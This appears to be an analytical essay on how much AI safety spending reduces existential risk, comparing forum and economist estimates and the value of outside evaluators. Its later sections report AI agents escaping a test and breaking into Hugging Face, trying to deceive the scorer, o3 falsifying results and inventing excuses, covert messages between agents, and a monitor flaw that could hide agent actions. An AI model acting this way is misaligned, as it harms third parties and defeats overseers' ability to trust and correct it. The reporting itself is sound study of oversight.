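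A foundation that plans to spend its whole endowment can compare each grant with its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it expects to make. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), discussed this idea in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, and put the cost at roughly $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, one basis point (one ten-thousandth) of a world saved costs $20 billion, so a billion dollars buys 0.05 basis points.

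Zhang was puzzled that Cotra's estimate was 200 times worse than $100 million per basis point. The two figures differ because Cotra's was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy studied that research because it could absorb a great deal of money and its benefits seemed fairly certain. Cotra considered the estimate conservative and thought spending on AI risk was more cost-effective, so for AI it is a lower bound on what each dollar achieves.

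The most recent estimate is Hazem's career model of 2026, which uses Shulman's rule that each doubling of the field's total spending removes a fixed share of the risk. If the field has already spent $2.4 billion, another billion is about half a doubling. At 5% per doubling and a starting risk of 20%, that billion lowers the risk by 50 basis points. Hazem mistakenly used a starting risk of 0.75%, which gives a reduction of about two basis points. The corrected figure of 25% gives 63.

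### The estimates side by side

The share column shows how much of the starting risk a billion dollars removes, except where the row names another sum.

| Estimate | Starting risk | Share removed | Basis points per billion | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Culture* | 10% | 30%, for $10M | 30,000 | Average over the programme |
| Salamon, 2009 | 64% | 12%, for about $65M | 11,400 | Average over the programme |
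| Shulman's rule, $2.4B already spent | 20% | 2.5% | 50 | Marginal |
| Shulman's rule, $10B already spent | 20% | 0.7% | 14 | Marginal |
| Hazem, 2026, as corrected | 25% | 2.5% | 63 | Marginal |
| Hazem, 2026, as first published | 0.75% | 2.5% | 2 | Marginal |
| Causal Networks Model, 2017 | 7% | 2% | 15 | Average over £5B |
| Reader of Lewis's post | 10% | 1% | 10 | Marginal |
| Zhang, 2021 | none given | none given | 10 | Price worth paying, at the margin |
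| Replies to Zhang | mostly none given | mostly none given | 1 to 40 | Marginal |
| Oxford Prioritisation Project, 2017 | 5% | 0.06% | 0.3 | Break-even with bed nets |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | Minimum for the next billion |
| Cotra, 2021 | none given | none given | 0.05 | Last dollar, pandemic work |
| Lewis, 2018 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | Average over $100B, all extinction risks |

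Karnofsky's view of the Singularity Institute would go at the bottom, at zero or below.

### Which guess matters most

The hundredfold gap between Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and that of Lewis's reader comes entirely from the starting risk. Greaves and MacAskill get 0.1 basis points and Lewis's reader gets ten, though both assume that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. With the reader's starting risk of 10%, Greaves and MacAskill would also get ten.

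The same holds for most modern estimates for AI. The starting risks range from 0.1% to 25%, a factor of 250, while the share of that risk that a billion dollars removes ranges only from 0.7% to 2.5%, a factor of less than four. Two people who disagree about the value of AI safety spending therefore probably disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

That agreement about the share is weak evidence that the share is right. The 1% figure is a round, modest-sounding number that isn't based on any study, and the people who chose it read one another's posts. Lewis chose a different share, and his result is 5,000 times lower than the 50 basis points from Shulman's rule. His lower starting risk accounts for a factor of 20, and his lower share accounts for the other 250. But he considered the risk of extinction from every cause, with spending of a billion dollars a year for a century, so his figure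 would be a poor guide to a young field with one main problem.

The very high early estimates depend more on how much effort their authors thought the problem would take. Salamon's $65 million is about 1/37 of $2.4 billion, so under logarithmic returns her estimate falls from 11,400 basis points to about 310. Replacing her starting risk of 64% with 20% lowers it to about 97, twice the result from Shulman's rule. The adjustment is rough because it treats an average as a marginal figure, but differences in field size and starting risk account for nearly all of the more than two-hundredfold gap between the two estimates.

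### Averages of uncertain numbers

All these calculations multiply single best guesses. Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that this is misleading because it hides how often AI risk is low. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, such as whether alignment is hard and whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The averages ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming somebody builds human-level AI.

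To preserve the disagreement that averaging would hide, Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to explain why we might see no alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 1.6%.

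The reason is that high probabilities at other steps cannot make up for a low one. If four steps are each 60% likely, one is 10% likely, and the sixth is certain, the risk is about 1.3%. A single very low probability makes the whole product small, and six steps give six chances for one to occur.

The expected effect of AI safety spending depends on the ordinary average of the risk. Bates found that this average stayed at around 15%, so the analysis doesn't show that the spending is worth only a tenth of what people thought. Suppose a donor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The ordinary average is about 20% and the geometric mean is 2%. A programme that removes a twentieth of the risk in either case would remove 0.005 percentage points if the risk is 0.1% and two points if it is 40%. The average gain is about one point, a twentieth of the ordinary average. Using the geometric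 mean would give only a tenth of a point. If the six answers are drawn independently, the average of the products must equal the product of the averages, apart from sampling error, so the original 18.7% was already a correct average. Bates agrees that most work that was cost-effective before the analysis remains so after it.

The result does matter if the share of the risk that money removes varies with the level of risk. If the 40% cases are the ones in which alignment is nearly impossible, a programme might remove a twentieth of the risk in the safe case and nothing in the dangerous one. The average gain would then be a quarter of a basis point instead of about a hundred. Multiplying the average risk by the average share would give about 50 basis points, which is far too high. Bates draws a different practical lesson, that finding out whether the risk is high or low may be worth a lot.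 A society that knew the risk was high might give up much of AI's economic benefit to reduce it, while one that knew it was low could keep that benefit.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. A random draw can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, although people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. If half the respondents say 90% at all six steps and half say 50%, the averages multiply to 12%, but the average of each person's own product is 27%. Something like this may have happened in the survey, because respondents who estimated the overall risk directly put it at 23.2% on average, while multiplying the steps gave 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that correlated answers can invalidate the method, and that a spread of opinions among people worried about AI isn't the same as a spread of possible worlds.

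Lewis ran into a related problem when he turned his estimate into a price. In his model, a billion dollars saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or one year for about $3,000. But the average price in his simulation was $9,200, because the cases in which the money achieves almost nothing have enormous prices that pull the average up. The $3,000 figure is the right one for a donor with a fixed sum, because it is based on the number of years of life the money is expected to save.

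### The charge that the numbers are invented

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews complained in Vox that such probabilities are "literally just made up". He wrote that nobody can tell whether a $1,000 gift to Yudkowsky's institute would lower the risk by one part in 10^17 or one part in 10^66. If future people number 10^52, the gift would be a brilliant donation at the first figure and worthless at the second.

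Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nobody should assign a probability of 10^-66 to a real event. He described a researcher who wins the lottery twice and then, when about to switch on a hostile AI, is carried off by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. He estimated that even this was about ten times more likely than 10^-66. Made-up numbers still have to be plausible, and sometimes every plausible number leads to the same decision. Alexander gave the example of a doctor who saves about four years of healthy life annually by treating patients, and could save about 300 by donating a tenth of her salary. The first figure could be wrong by a factor of fifty without changing the conclusion.

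The reply works well against Matthews's 49 orders of magnitude. At rates between 0.01 and 50 basis points per billion, a $1,000 gift lowers the risk by between one in a trillion and five in a billion, vastly more than either of his numbers. But the highest rate is 5,000 times the lowest, and that range is still too wide for many decisions. Saving a life by preventing malaria costs about $5,000, so a billion dollars saves about 200,000 people, or a quarter of a basis point of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, and count every life equally, AI safety spending is expected to save forty times as many lives as bed nets at ten basis points per billion, and one twenty-fifth as many at 0.01. The choice between AI safety and bed nets therefore depends on which guess is right, unlike the doctor's choice.

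Someone who gives to malaria prevention because the AI numbers are invented, and who counts only people alive today, is still acting on a guess that a billion dollars spent on AI safety lowers the risk by less than a quarter of a basis point. Nobody can criticise that guess until someone writes it down. Hazem published a starting risk, so a reader could spot the mistake in it.

The philosopher David Thorstad instead disputes how much reducing the risk by a basis point is worth. He argues that if the risk stays high in every later century, surviving this one mostly postpones the catastrophe and saves far fewer future people than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. His objection would not change the figures in the table.

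A more damaging charge is that people pick inputs to reach an answer they already like. The two 80% figures in Salamon's slide seemed to Yudkowsky to come from somebody unconsciously trying to sound reasonable. One person who replied to Zhang worked backwards openly, assuming that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and then calculating the price of a basis point that would make this true. The result was between $34 million and $340 million, a range that includes Zhang's $100 million. Zhang had also worked partly backwards, from a project that funders had recently become more favorable towards. When people derive the effect of money from what funders already pay for, agreement among their estimates can't show that the funders are right.

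Karnofsky's 2011 remedy was to treat an explicit estimate as weak evidence and combine it with what one already believes about charities in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor starts out expecting about 0.1 basis points per billion and is fairly sure this is right to within a factor of ten. A model then gives ten, but the donor trusts it only to within a factor of a hundred. Weighting each figure by its precision on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.25, which is only 2.5 times the donor's starting figure, even though the model's estimate was a hundred times higher. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* disputes that this adjustment is enough to rule out giving to reduce existential risk. The result depends heavily on how firm the donor's starting belief is. If it were as uncertain as the model's estimate, the combined figure would be one basis point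 per billion, four times as high. The record of ordinary charities, most of which never tried to prevent a catastrophe, doesn't obviously justify a firm belief about those that do.

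## Economists' models of how much risk reduction is worth buying

Economists have mostly started with the risk and asked how much a society should pay to eliminate it, whereas the forum estimates measure how much risk a given sum of money removes. Economists use the same tools governments use to decide whether a crash barrier or a clean-air rule is worth its cost.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the *value of a statistical life*, the roughly $10 million that US agencies will spend to prevent one expected death. At that value, sparing someone a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, this amount spread over that period comes to more than 5% of GDP a year. On a similar scale, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19 to limit a disease with a mortality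 rate of about 0.3%. Jones's calculation leaves out future generations. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation (spending that lowers the risk) over a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it AI either kills everyone or leaves them to enjoy the rest of their lives. The probability of extinction depends on mitigation spending per person, *x*:

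δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, *N* is the number of people paying, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Even unlimited spending only lowers the risk to (1 − φ)δ₀.

People should keep spending until another dollar on mitigation does no more good than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

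spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. For a lower bound, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

His baseline also assumes a starting risk of 1%. Half of that is avoidable, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The optimum is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one input at a time moves the optimum to as low as 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and as high as 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as their own.

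Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and most other inputs over similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model this happens, roughly, when

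share of avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP × years of spending × value of the avoidable risk < 1

with the last term measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same goes for a starting risk of 0.1%.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

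### A mismatch of units

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years uses up 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. Jones values removing all of the avoidable risk at 0.6 years of GDP. The spending removes two thirds of that risk, so people pay 1.58 years of GDP for a reduction worth 0.4 years.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but the value of a life in single years of income. That value is about 120 years' income after allowing for the decade that passes first. His equation gives 15.8% when the value is entered as 120, but zero when it is entered as 12, the same value in ten-year units.

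The correction divides the benefit by ten, so a starting risk ten times as high would cancel it. With a starting risk of 10% and the other inputs unchanged, optimal spending is still 15.8% of GDP a year. At 5%, the lower of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it is about 8% of GDP, and at starting risks below roughly 2.4% it is zero. The simulations use starting risks of at most 2%, so the same correction would lower their average optimal spending and raise the share of runs where the optimum is zero to well above a third.

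The lower bound also falls, from 1.8% to 0.18% a year, or about $1,000 per person over the decade. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* reaches the same $1,000 by multiplying $100,000 by the elasticity of 0.01, with question marks over the step. For the whole country, that amount is $34 billion a year, still about 18 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. So the claim that society spends too little may well still hold after the correction, if the elasticity is about right.

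### Half the avoidable risk for a year's GDP

Nobody has measured that elasticity or tested the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Jones acknowledges this and varies that share from 0% to 99% in the simulations. But these values are still guesses, so they don't provide evidence about the effect of safety spending.

Spending 1% of US GDP each year for ten years costs about $2.9 trillion. On the baseline assumption, it lowers the risk by about 3.3 basis points. That is roughly a thousandth of a basis point per billion dollars, a tenth of the lowest forum estimate.

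Such a low rate can come close to justifying trillions of dollars because the value assigned to lives is so high. One basis point of extinction risk means 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, and preventing them is worth $340 billion at $10 million each. Spending is therefore worth its cost if each billion dollars reduces the risk by at least 0.003 basis points. In Jones's baseline, the reduction is about 2.5 times too small. The spending would be worth its cost if the starting risk were 3%, or if survival were worth three times as much, as it is in his version with a future generation.

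A donor who could buy bed nets instead would need some 85 times as much risk reduction per dollar, or about a quarter of a basis point per billion. A commenter raised this objection under Impatient_Longtermist's (2025) forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). The poster replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and count mainly their own citizens. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the conclusion doesn't apply to philanthropists.

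Under Shulman's rule, with a 20% starting risk and $2.4 billion already spent, the next billion dollars lowers the risk by 50 basis points, more than 40,000 times Jones's rate. The difference in starting risk (20% against 1%) accounts for a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of about 2,000 comes from different assumptions about how much money reduces risk, especially the money spent early. The first billion does hardly more than the thousandth on Jones's curve, but much more under Shulman's rule. Over the same $2.9 trillion, Shulman's rule would remove about 41% of the risk and Jones's curve 3.3%, a gap of only about twelvefold.

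Combining Shulman's 5% per doubling with Jones's 1% risk and a value of $10 million per life gives an optimum of very roughly $1.5 trillion over ten years, or half a percent of GDP a year. That isn't far from the $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, that Jones called straightforward to justify in a talk in August 2025. But the estimate assumes that the 5% holds for nine more doublings, which is far beyond anything the field has tried.

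### Paying to remove the whole risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity. They ask how much extinction risk the planner would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. They do not model how effective spending is.

In Growiec and Prettner's main example, AI takes over all important decisions and the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, a planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for this growth. With a somewhat stronger aversion to risk, which they consider more realistic, the planner would accept only a 0.28% chance. At that level of risk aversion, welfare has a ceiling, and people today are already so near it that even 30%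 growth adds little.

How near they are depends on what counts as the minimum for survival. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. An American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so this multiple implies that a person could survive on about one dollar a year. If people consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

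Medical progress could further raise the risk that people would accept. In an earlier model by Jones, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and fairly risk-averse people accept at most a 2% chance that it kills everyone. If AI would also halve death rates, they accept about a 25% chance, because dying of cancer is no better for them than dying from AI. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that such benefits would strengthen the case for taking the risk, but leave them out of their main results.

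The second question concerns the less risk-averse planner, who would accept a 45% risk. Even this planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds because, in an economy growing by 30% a year, giving up seven eighths of consumption leaves people only about seven years behind where they would have been.

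That price is for cutting the risk from 10% to zero, and Growiec and Prettner don't name a programme that could do it. They nevertheless conclude that the world underinvests colossally in safety research, which follows only if the research reduces the risk at least a little. A programme that cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% would be worth only about 2% of consumption a year to the same planner. That is still vastly more than anyone spends on safety research, so even weak research could justify a much larger budget.

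### A list of things to buy

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley propose a package of specific projects for the US government that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccines and protective equipment against pandemics, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They want an argument that voters could accept without caring about the distant future, so they count only American lives and use standard cost-benefit rules.

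They use published estimates to put the risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least five billion people, which is not quite the same as an existential catastrophe. They assume that the package would lower this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the benefit comes only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

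Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. At that reduction, with a more typical value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. In the common unit, the minimum is 0.025 basis points per billion dollars and the best guess is 0.125, or about 20 and 100 times the rate in Jones's baseline. The starting risks are similar, so nearly all of this difference comes from how effective each model assumes the spending to be.

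Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point estimate with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about in ours. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this a low bar. It may be, but the thought experiment only restates the probability in a form that is easier to judge.

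Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for their pandemic measures. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has happened about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The size of the reduction is still a judgement, but the frequency and the damage come from experience. AI safety has no such record. It also gets at most $10 billion of the package, and they don't say how much of the 0.1 points it contributes, so their result can't show that the AI part pays for itself.

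### What governments pay for

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of US government spending has halved the chance of an asteroid impact that devastates the country. Over ten years, this lowers the probability by 0.12 basis points, which implies that the government values an American life at about $750,000, a tenth of the figure she takes as Jones's benchmark.

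One possible reason is that deflecting an asteroid protects every country, so each would like another to pay. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI. If the United States accepted costly limits on AI, other countries could free-ride, or take more risks themselves to get the economic benefits. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept up spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

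| Estimate | Starting risk | Cost | Fall in risk, in basis points | Basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1% of GDP for ten years | 1% | $2.9 trillion | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 1.85% | $400 billion | 10 | 0.025 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | 1.85% | $400 billion | 50 | 0.125 |
| Chevalier, asteroids | 0.0024% | $3 billion | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 10% | none given | 1,000 | none |

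Asteroid defence buys about 35 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones assumes for AI, although the starting risk is about 400 times lower. Engineers know they have to find an asteroid early and push it off course. Chevalier's estimate that this would halve the risk is a rough guess, but it rests on a method that has worked once, in 2022, when NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

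It is much less clear what $100 billion a year for AI safety would buy. Lashkari doubts that mitigation is separate from AI development, since most of the measures experts propose would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. Gans underrates research whose value nobody yet knows, but his argument exposes a gap in Jones's model, which assumes that safety spending doesn't affect how fast incomes grow. If slowing AI is the measure that works, its main drawback will be that economic growth and medical advances come later or never.

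## Funding technical safety research

Funding technical safety research lowers the risk only if AI companies use the results. In July 2026, OpenAI already monitored many of its models' *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. But it did not run those monitors on the security test from which its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors with this incident in mind.

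### Three results and what became of them

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, two outside researchers began reviewing its monitoring system. One came from Redwood Research and the other from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had three weeks of access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

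This is about as direct a path from a donation to a changed safeguard as a funder could hope for, and it was cheap. Two people working for three weeks would cost about $115,000 even at $1 million per researcher-year. That estimate leaves out the years of funding that made both groups good enough for OpenAI to let in. OpenAI might also have found some of the flaws itself, since it was expanding the system at the time.

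METR and Redwood also investigated the break-in and published 91 pages on it in August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and spent most of their effort trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to fail them for cheating. Press accounts commonly said instead that the agents broke in to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were trying to deceive whoever graded them.

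After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It is also expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

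It is hard to say how much of this came from METR and Redwood. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits them with informing the company's own analysis. But OpenAI also had its own investigators and the security firm CrowdStrike working on the incident, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Most of the changes would probably have happened without them. Donors mainly paid for an account of the events written outside OpenAI.

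An earlier warning about the same kind of behaviour did not delay a release. In April 2025 METR spent three weeks testing o3, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it cheated in 1% to 2% of test cases, for example by falsifying how fast its code ran. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 would promise not to use a certain tool, use it anyway, and then invent an excuse. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reported both findings when the model was released.

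Releasing o3 may still have been the right decision, since METR did not think the evidence showed that the model was inherently dangerous. OpenAI did not ignore the problem either. It had known about such cheating for a decade, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. But more complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Apollo were right about the behaviour in 2025, but they had no solution, and OpenAI did not consider the problem bad enough to wait for one.

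METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model and the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The evaluation covered a model OpenAI was about to sell, not the internal prototype that led the attack.

### What anyone has measured

A funder would like to know how much safer AI systems get for each extra million dollars. The closest available measurements come from OpenAI's own account of the incident. OpenAI repeated the security test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But during one of the prototype's training runs, it also found rising rates of cheating and of unauthorised messages between agents. Some safeguards can therefore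 work very well while the underlying behaviour gets worse, and a donor who looked at only one of these measurements would be misled.

Neither measurement separates outside work from what OpenAI's staff did. Counting safety papers by where their authors work wouldn't show how much outside work mattered either, because a paper that no company uses counts as much as one that changes how every company trains its models. The three cases above are better evidence of influence, though they are few, all involve one company, and come from a period when outside researchers received unusual attention.

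### What makes a company act

The monitoring review led to quick fixes but the o3 findings did not lead to a delay, probably because patching a vulnerability takes only some engineers' time, while delaying a model makes a company lose revenue and perhaps its lead. OpenAI did accept a delay in the summer of 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company in public.

The same embarrassment got outside evaluators into AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic then gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information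 and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's version, announced in November, is more limited. It chose four research labs, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the team members and picks the staff they may talk to. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says nobody gets to read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships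 with the groups.

Outside findings also need someone inside the company to argue for them. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. thezvi thinks the firings could discourage others from talking to outsiders, whether or not the company had good grounds.

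### Outside groups compared with company teams

An employee on a company's safety team can usually see the newest models, the training data and colleagues' messages without negotiating for access, while outsiders get what their contract allows. CNA, NDTV, thezvi and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* report the terms below.

| Work | People and time | Access | Publication |
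|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the break-in | Three people, six days on site | Over 1,000 transcripts, mostly from one week | Full report, on a scope OpenAI set |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitors | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents, some staff | Broad summary; could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto; METR can dispute redactions in public |
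| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No results on internal-only models |

The time limits hampered the investigation of the break-in. Ajeya Cotra, who made one of the published last-dollar estimates, now works at METR and took part in the investigation. Cotra said in the article The Indian Express carried that the team did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day at OpenAI. The investigation also did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks was probably more important. A few more days, or one more week of logs, might have helped more than another large grant, but only OpenAI could provide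 them.

Company teams also have far more computing power. The Alignment Project, the British government's research fund, typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, sometimes with additional computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits on the lab's platform. Grants of this size pay for useful experiments on existing models but not for training a leading one. Business Today reports that OpenAI thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs big models, and that outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

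The outsiders' main advantage is their independence, but it is incomplete. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on private donors and public bodies. But METR and Redwood noted in their report that their work depends on good relations with the companies. Stan foresees a financial dependence as well, because if the next wave of donations comes from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders, the budget for scrutinising these companies will rise and fall with their share prices.

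In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. They did this without a donor, so it counts as part of what would happen anyway, and it reduces what outside testers add. However, the tests covered only models that were already released, and a company has commercial reasons to be careful about what it says about a competitor and what it lets a competitor see.

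Outside testing can also go wrong. In 2026, two of OpenAI's testing partners reported that models had acted beyond the intended limits of their tests (OpenAI, 2026). Some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A donor who pays for more of these tests should therefore also pay for secure places to run them.

### Buying research without hiring

Coefficient Giving gave Geoffrey Irving's Resolution $160 million for theoretical safety research, which AI companies mostly don't do. Their safety teams tend to train a model, look for bad behaviour and correct it. Resolution thinks this cannot show in advance that a much more capable system will behave well where nobody can test it. It wants theory that could show this, such as a proof that training a model in a certain way for long enough makes unsafe behaviour very rare. Nobody has such a proof for the neural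 networks that companies use, so Resolution hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Resolution aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years, so the full grant comes to between $2 million and $4 million per planned employee, over however many years it lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* mentions that by August Resolution had nearly 30 people and was looking for somebody to run its operations. Coefficient Giving made its decision six weeks after the first conversation, which is fast for such a sum, and says it has deliberately shortened its investigations.

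Much of the money per person is for AI systems that do research. These systems can now run experiments and prove new mathematical results, so a funder can buy more research by paying for computing time. Resolution argues that theory benefits most. An AI system can produce thousands of plausible ideas about alignment, but someone has to discard the bad ones. Proofs filter these ideas more strictly than experiments do, and using both catches more errors than using either alone. This could let a small group catch up with companies that have far more staff and computing power.

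Human judgement becomes scarce instead. Suppose choosing the questions and checking the answers makes up a fifth of the work in a research project, and AI does the rest instantly and for free. Each researcher can then finish at most five times as many projects, however much the funder spends on computing. A computer can check a proof, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system. Resolution acknowledges that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof would leave doubts that an experiment could reduce.

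At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. This is a serious problem for using AI to study misbehaving AI. It may ease as models improve, but the models being investigated can also become more persuasive.

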